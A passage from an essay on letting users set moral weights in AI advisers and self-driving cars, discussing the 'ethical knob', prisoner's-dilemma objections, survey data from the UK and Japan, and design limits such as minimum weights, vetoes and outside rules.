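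A system could calculate the verdict under several reasonable defaults and ask the user only when the verdicts differ. Take Tom's lie to get his friend to hospital, with contributions of -0.60 for honesty and +0.80 for well-being. Equal weights give a total of +0.10. Rescaling the average and median profiles of the three people to cover just these two considerations gives totals of about +0.06 and +0.33. All three totals are positive, so the system can approve the lie without asking. For the lie to protect the friend's feelings, the total is negative under equal weights and the average profile but positive under the median, so the system should ask how much honesty matters to the user before it gives a verdict.

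## Should users be free to set any weights they like?

If a system asks users how much honesty matters, some will say it hardly matters. Philosophers and lawyers have debated whether users should be free to choose any weights for self-driving cars, where those weights could determine who dies in a crash.

### A knob for moral settings

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, imagine a dial that the passenger of a self-driving car sets in advance, for crashes in which someone will be killed whatever the car does. At one end, the car sacrifices its passengers to save other people. At the other, it saves its passengers even if other people die as a result. In the middle, it gives every life equal weight and minimises deaths.

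The case for the knob is partly legal. A driver who runs over a pedestrian to save her own life can often plead necessity, a defence for people in serious danger they did not cause. A programmer who makes the same choice in advance is in no danger, so the defence may not cover him. The knob returns the choice to the person whose life is at stake, and she can change the setting when, for example, she has a child on board.

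Real crashes involve probabilities, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a continuous version. The passenger's life gets a weight between 0 and 1, another person's life gets the rest, and the car multiplies each weight by that person's probability of death. This is reweighting, with the probabilities as the fixed scores. With a weight of 0.6 on the passenger, a 50% chance that swerving kills her counts as 0.30. A 90% chance that going straight kills a pedestrian counts as 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk is 70%, it counts as 0.28 and the car goes straight, though with equal weights it would still swerve.

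At a weight of 0.95 on the passenger's life, the car will go straight and kill a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 10% risk of death, because the weighted harm is 0.05 if it goes straight and 0.095 if it doesn't. The choice reverses at a weight of about 0.91. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law would accept such a setting, and leave each legal system to decide how much selfishness to allow.

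Patrick Lin, an ethicist at California Polytechnic State University, called adjustable settings a terrible idea in 2014. Contissa and colleagues report his argument that a manufacturer who builds a knob with an illegal setting is liable for the result along with the passenger. This counts against an unlimited knob, but a manufacturer could meet the objection by removing the illegal settings.

Lin's other worry is harder to answer. Stanford CIS's *You or the pedestrian* quotes him comparing crash programming to a targeting algorithm for military weapons. He suggested that cars might be programmed to hit motorcyclists with helmets instead of those without, which would penalise people for being careful. But a single setting for every car could do that too, so the worry is no particular reason to take the choice away from users.

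### When everyone protects themselves

Gogoll and Müller object that if everyone picks the setting that is safest for them, everyone ends up in more danger. In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović summarises their argument as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by being selfish whatever the others do, but everyone does worse if all are selfish than if all cooperate.

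In *Autonomous cars*, a set of slides on the argument, Pan (2022) describes three people travelling in two cars, with each person equally likely to be in either. In a crash that forces a choice, settings that minimise harm lead to 1 expected death, compared with 1.5 for selfish settings.

These figures follow if one car carries two people, the other carries one, and each car is equally likely to have to choose. A car that minimises harm always sacrifices the person travelling alone. A selfish car saves its own occupants, so it kills one person half the time and two people the other half. The same assumptions give the risk of death for one of the three, whom Pan calls Johanna.

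| Johanna's setting | Others minimise harm | Others are selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise harm | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Selfish | 1/6 | 1/2 |

The selfish setting lowers Johanna's risk by 1/6 in both columns, because it saves her when she is alone in the car that has to choose. The other two people face the same figures, so all three choose the selfish setting, and each has a risk of 1/2 when they could have had 1/3. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the government should require one setting for all cars, which Bracanović quotes as "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

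The argument depends on Johanna being equally likely to be in either car. If she always drives alone, a mandatory harm-minimising setting makes her less safe, because she would die in every crash of this kind, compared with only half of them if everyone used selfish settings.

It also requires people to choose selfishly. Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022), in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, surveyed 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan. When participants could choose the program for their own car, only 23% in the UK and 16% in Japan wanted it to protect its occupants. The most popular choice in the UK was to save the most lives (46%), and in Japan it was to save pedestrians (57%). But when participants imagined that a young relative would often be a passenger, the share who chose to protect occupants rose to 57% in the UK and 40% in Japan. People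 seem to be more partial towards their families than towards themselves, at least in surveys.

A mandatory setting could also put people off buying the cars. In the UK, 74% said they were likely to buy a driverless car when the survey didn't specify how it was programmed, but only 47% would buy one if all cars had to protect their occupants. In Japan, the figure fell from 82% to 60% if all cars had to protect pedestrians. Takaguchi and colleagues told participants that driverless cars would cut accidents by at least 90%. If that is right, a rule that saves lives in rare dilemmas could cause more deaths than it prevents by keeping people in ordinary cars.

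About 77% of the UK participants and 79% of the Japanese participants would buy a car under at least one of the three programs, so offering a choice might win back most of the lost buyers. However, each question described a world in which all cars had the same program, so the answers don't show whether people would buy a car if strangers were free to choose selfish settings.

The two columns in Johanna's table differ because other people's settings affect her risk, and this difference is the table's most important feature for moral advice. Suppose a man with no dependants asks an adviser whether to spend his savings on a year of travel. His neighbour's weights don't affect how the year turns out, so a table for his choice would have two identical columns. The two men would have nothing to cooperate about, and the prisoner's dilemma would give no reason to restrict his weights.

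The lie to the friend falls somewhere between these cases. The friend bears part of the harm, and if everyone's adviser approved of convenient lies, people would have less reason to believe their friends. But a person can reject advice, whereas a car carries out its setting in a fraction of a second.

### Applying a person's values or questioning them

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, propose an adviser that takes the user's values as given. For example, a person might want to recycle an empty cup but not know what it is made of, or what happens to the waste from a particular bin. The software would find the facts and recommend the option that best fits the user's principles. If users can't state their principles, it would infer rules from their answers about what is right in various situations, and store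 those rules.

They model the adviser on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. Unlike Firth's observer, the adviser gets its moral criteria from the user, so its recommendations hold only if those criteria are the user's principles.

Giubilini and Savulescu cite research in which racist intuitions distort the judgments of people committed to equality. An adviser that worked from their stated commitment could correct for this common kind of failure. But if a user's stated principles were themselves racist, the adviser would apply them just as consistently.

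Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, prefer an assistant that questions its user, as Socrates did. In a passage quoted in *AI Moral Enhancement*, they write that "the aim is to help the agent to learn to reason ethically", rather than learn which actions fit a given set of values. The assistant would supply evidence, clarify concepts, check the logic of an argument and make users aware of their limitations. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara describes a later version that works by continuous questioning.

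*Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* adds that advisers that take users' values as given overlook how often those values change or aren't held explicitly. A stored profile can therefore become outdated. If a user follows the advice and the system learns from their choices, those choices will seem to confirm the old weights. Tailored advice could plausibly entrench someone's views this way, but the philosophical arguments on either side don't establish how often it would happen.

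Questioning users also has drawbacks. Giubilini and Savulescu start from the fact that people at a supermarket shelf lack the time to think a choice through, and a Socratic dialogue would take even longer. The questions also carry moral assumptions. Lara and Deckers want their assistant to assess whether a judgment is ethically plausible, and *AI Moral Enhancement* points out that this brings in moral content of its own. A system that queried a weight of 0.05 on honesty but never a weight of 0.6 would push users towards giving honesty more weight, even though they would remain free to choose.

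A reweighting system could do some of both by asking its questions only in close cases. Before approving Nora's lie, for instance, it might ask whether she would still put her friend's well-being first if he had asked her for the truth.

### Three kinds of limit

A *minimum weight* is the lowest weight that users may give a consideration. In the earlier example of the lie, if the friend's right to know and loyalty each have a weight of 0.2, honesty and well-being share the other 0.6. The lie is then unacceptable whenever honesty's weight is above 0.28. The table shows which verdicts are still possible when honesty has a minimum weight.

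| Minimum weight on honesty | Weights the user can choose | Share of those weights that approve of the lie |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 0.60 | 47% |
| 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.60 | 36% |
| 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.60 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.60 | 9% |
| 0.30 | 0.30 to 0.60 | 0% |

With a minimum of 0.30, every permitted profile gives a verdict against the lie. Nora, who gave honesty 0.2 and well-being 0.4, would have to give them 0.3 each, and her total would fall from +0.108 to -0.027. She could still move honesty's weight between 0.30 and 0.60 and watch the total change, but the verdict would stay the same. A limit can therefore decide a case even though users still seem to have a choice. To avoid misleading her, the system should show that no permitted weights would produce a verdict in favor of the lie, along with the verdict her own weights would have given.

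The minimum has this effect only because the weights on the right to know and loyalty stay at 0.2. If both could fall to 0, a user could give honesty 0.30 and well-being 0.70, and the lie would be acceptable with a total of +0.225. A minimum on honesty alone would have to be about 0.47 to exclude every profile that makes the lie acceptable.

Several small minimums can have the same effect, however. If the designers require at least 0.30 for honesty and at least 0.2 each for the right to know and loyalty, the user has 0.3 left to distribute. Even if the user gives all of it to well-being, the total is -0.027, so the lie is unacceptable under every permitted profile.

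The same three minimums don't settle the case in which Tom lies to get his friend to hospital. After rescaling the weights to honesty and well-being alone, the total is +0.10 if each starts at 0.3, but about -0.13 if honesty starts at 0.4 and well-being at 0.2. Designers can't tell from a minimum which cases it will settle, so they would have to test it on many cases before adopting it.

A minimum also doesn't guarantee that a grave wrong will decide the verdict. If an action has the worst possible contribution, -1, on a consideration with a weight of 0.30, a contribution of +0.5 on everything else outweighs it (-0.30 + 0.35 = +0.05).

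A *veto* does give that guarantee. It rules out an action whenever one consideration's contribution falls below a fixed level, whatever that consideration's weight. The earlier rule against contributions below -0.7, which ruled out the lie, is a veto. But a veto makes the verdict depend heavily on a single score. If honesty's relevance were 0.87 instead of 0.9, its contribution would be -0.696 instead of -0.72, so the veto would no longer apply, and Nora's total would be positive. The language models in the *VALUEFLOW* comparison differed by far more than this, so vetoes are safest for considerations whose scores rarely come near the threshold.

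Some users will want vetoes of their own. If the woman with a religious duty never to speak falsely thinks that no benefit could outweigh it, a veto describes her view better than a weight does.

Vetoes can also rule out every option. Bracanović quotes the German ethics commission on automated driving, which wrote that human lives "must not be 'offset' against each other". If a car's rules veto any action that kills someone, and both swerving and going straight would do so, the car has no permitted action left and needs a fallback. Bracanović would give cars no rule for choosing one life over another. The car would still have to go somewhere, so its ordinary driving software would in effect be the fallback.

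An *outside rule* applies before or after the calculation and uses neither the weights nor the scores. *Coping with Moral Dilemmas in German Criminal Law Theory and Justice* describes one in German criminal law. The driver of a full school bus may not deliberately run over a pedestrian to avoid a collision that would kill everyone on board. A court may excuse the driver because of the terrible situation, but the act remains unlawful however many lives it saves.

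Outside rules can also determine when a user's weights apply. In Contissa and colleagues' design, the knob only has an effect when the passenger's life is at stake. Otherwise, a car that must hit either several pedestrians or one passer-by minimises deaths. A moral adviser could likewise use personal weights for the user's own affairs and shared weights when other people bear the risk.

People can understand and dispute a rule like this without doing any arithmetic, but someone still has to decide which cases it covers. Nora might think what she tells her friend is her own affair, and her friend might disagree. If a language model makes that decision, misreading the case could matter more than any weight.

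### Who could set the limits

Contissa and colleagues expect legislators or courts to decide how selfish a setting may be. The usual reason for limits is harm to people who haven't agreed to it. Bracanović argues in Kantian terms that we can assume a delivery driver agrees to bring us a pizza, but not that a pedestrian agrees to die so that we can live. This is a good reason to limit the settings on cars, and to limit advice that will harm someone else if followed. It offers little support for limits on advice about the user's own life. The remaining reason for those limits is that some weights are bad for the user or mistaken, and a system that questions such weights interferes less than one that forbids them.

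Insurers could discourage selfish settings without banning them. Contissa and colleagues suggest a higher premium, or more limited cover, for passengers who put their own lives far above other people's. However, wealthy passengers could more easily afford the higher premium, and so could be more selfish.

Developers can set limits quickly, and the large AI companies already have some fixed rules for their models. If developers are liable for illegal settings, as Lin argued, they have a reason to keep well inside the law, so their limits could be stricter than any legislature has approved.

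Takaguchi and colleagues want some kind of democratic process, informed by ethics, to decide how to value lives. Even after a vote, many people would be bound by a limit they reject. When asked which program all cars should have, 55% of respondents in the UK chose the one that saves the most lives, and 55% in Japan chose the one that saves pedestrians. Bracanović adds that a majority can be wrong and a referendum doesn't settle whether a practice is right.

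Takaguchi and colleagues suggest that governments could allow personal settings while most cars still have human drivers, then require all cars to save the most lives once most cars are driverless. By then, a mandatory setting could no longer lead many buyers to return to more dangerous cars.
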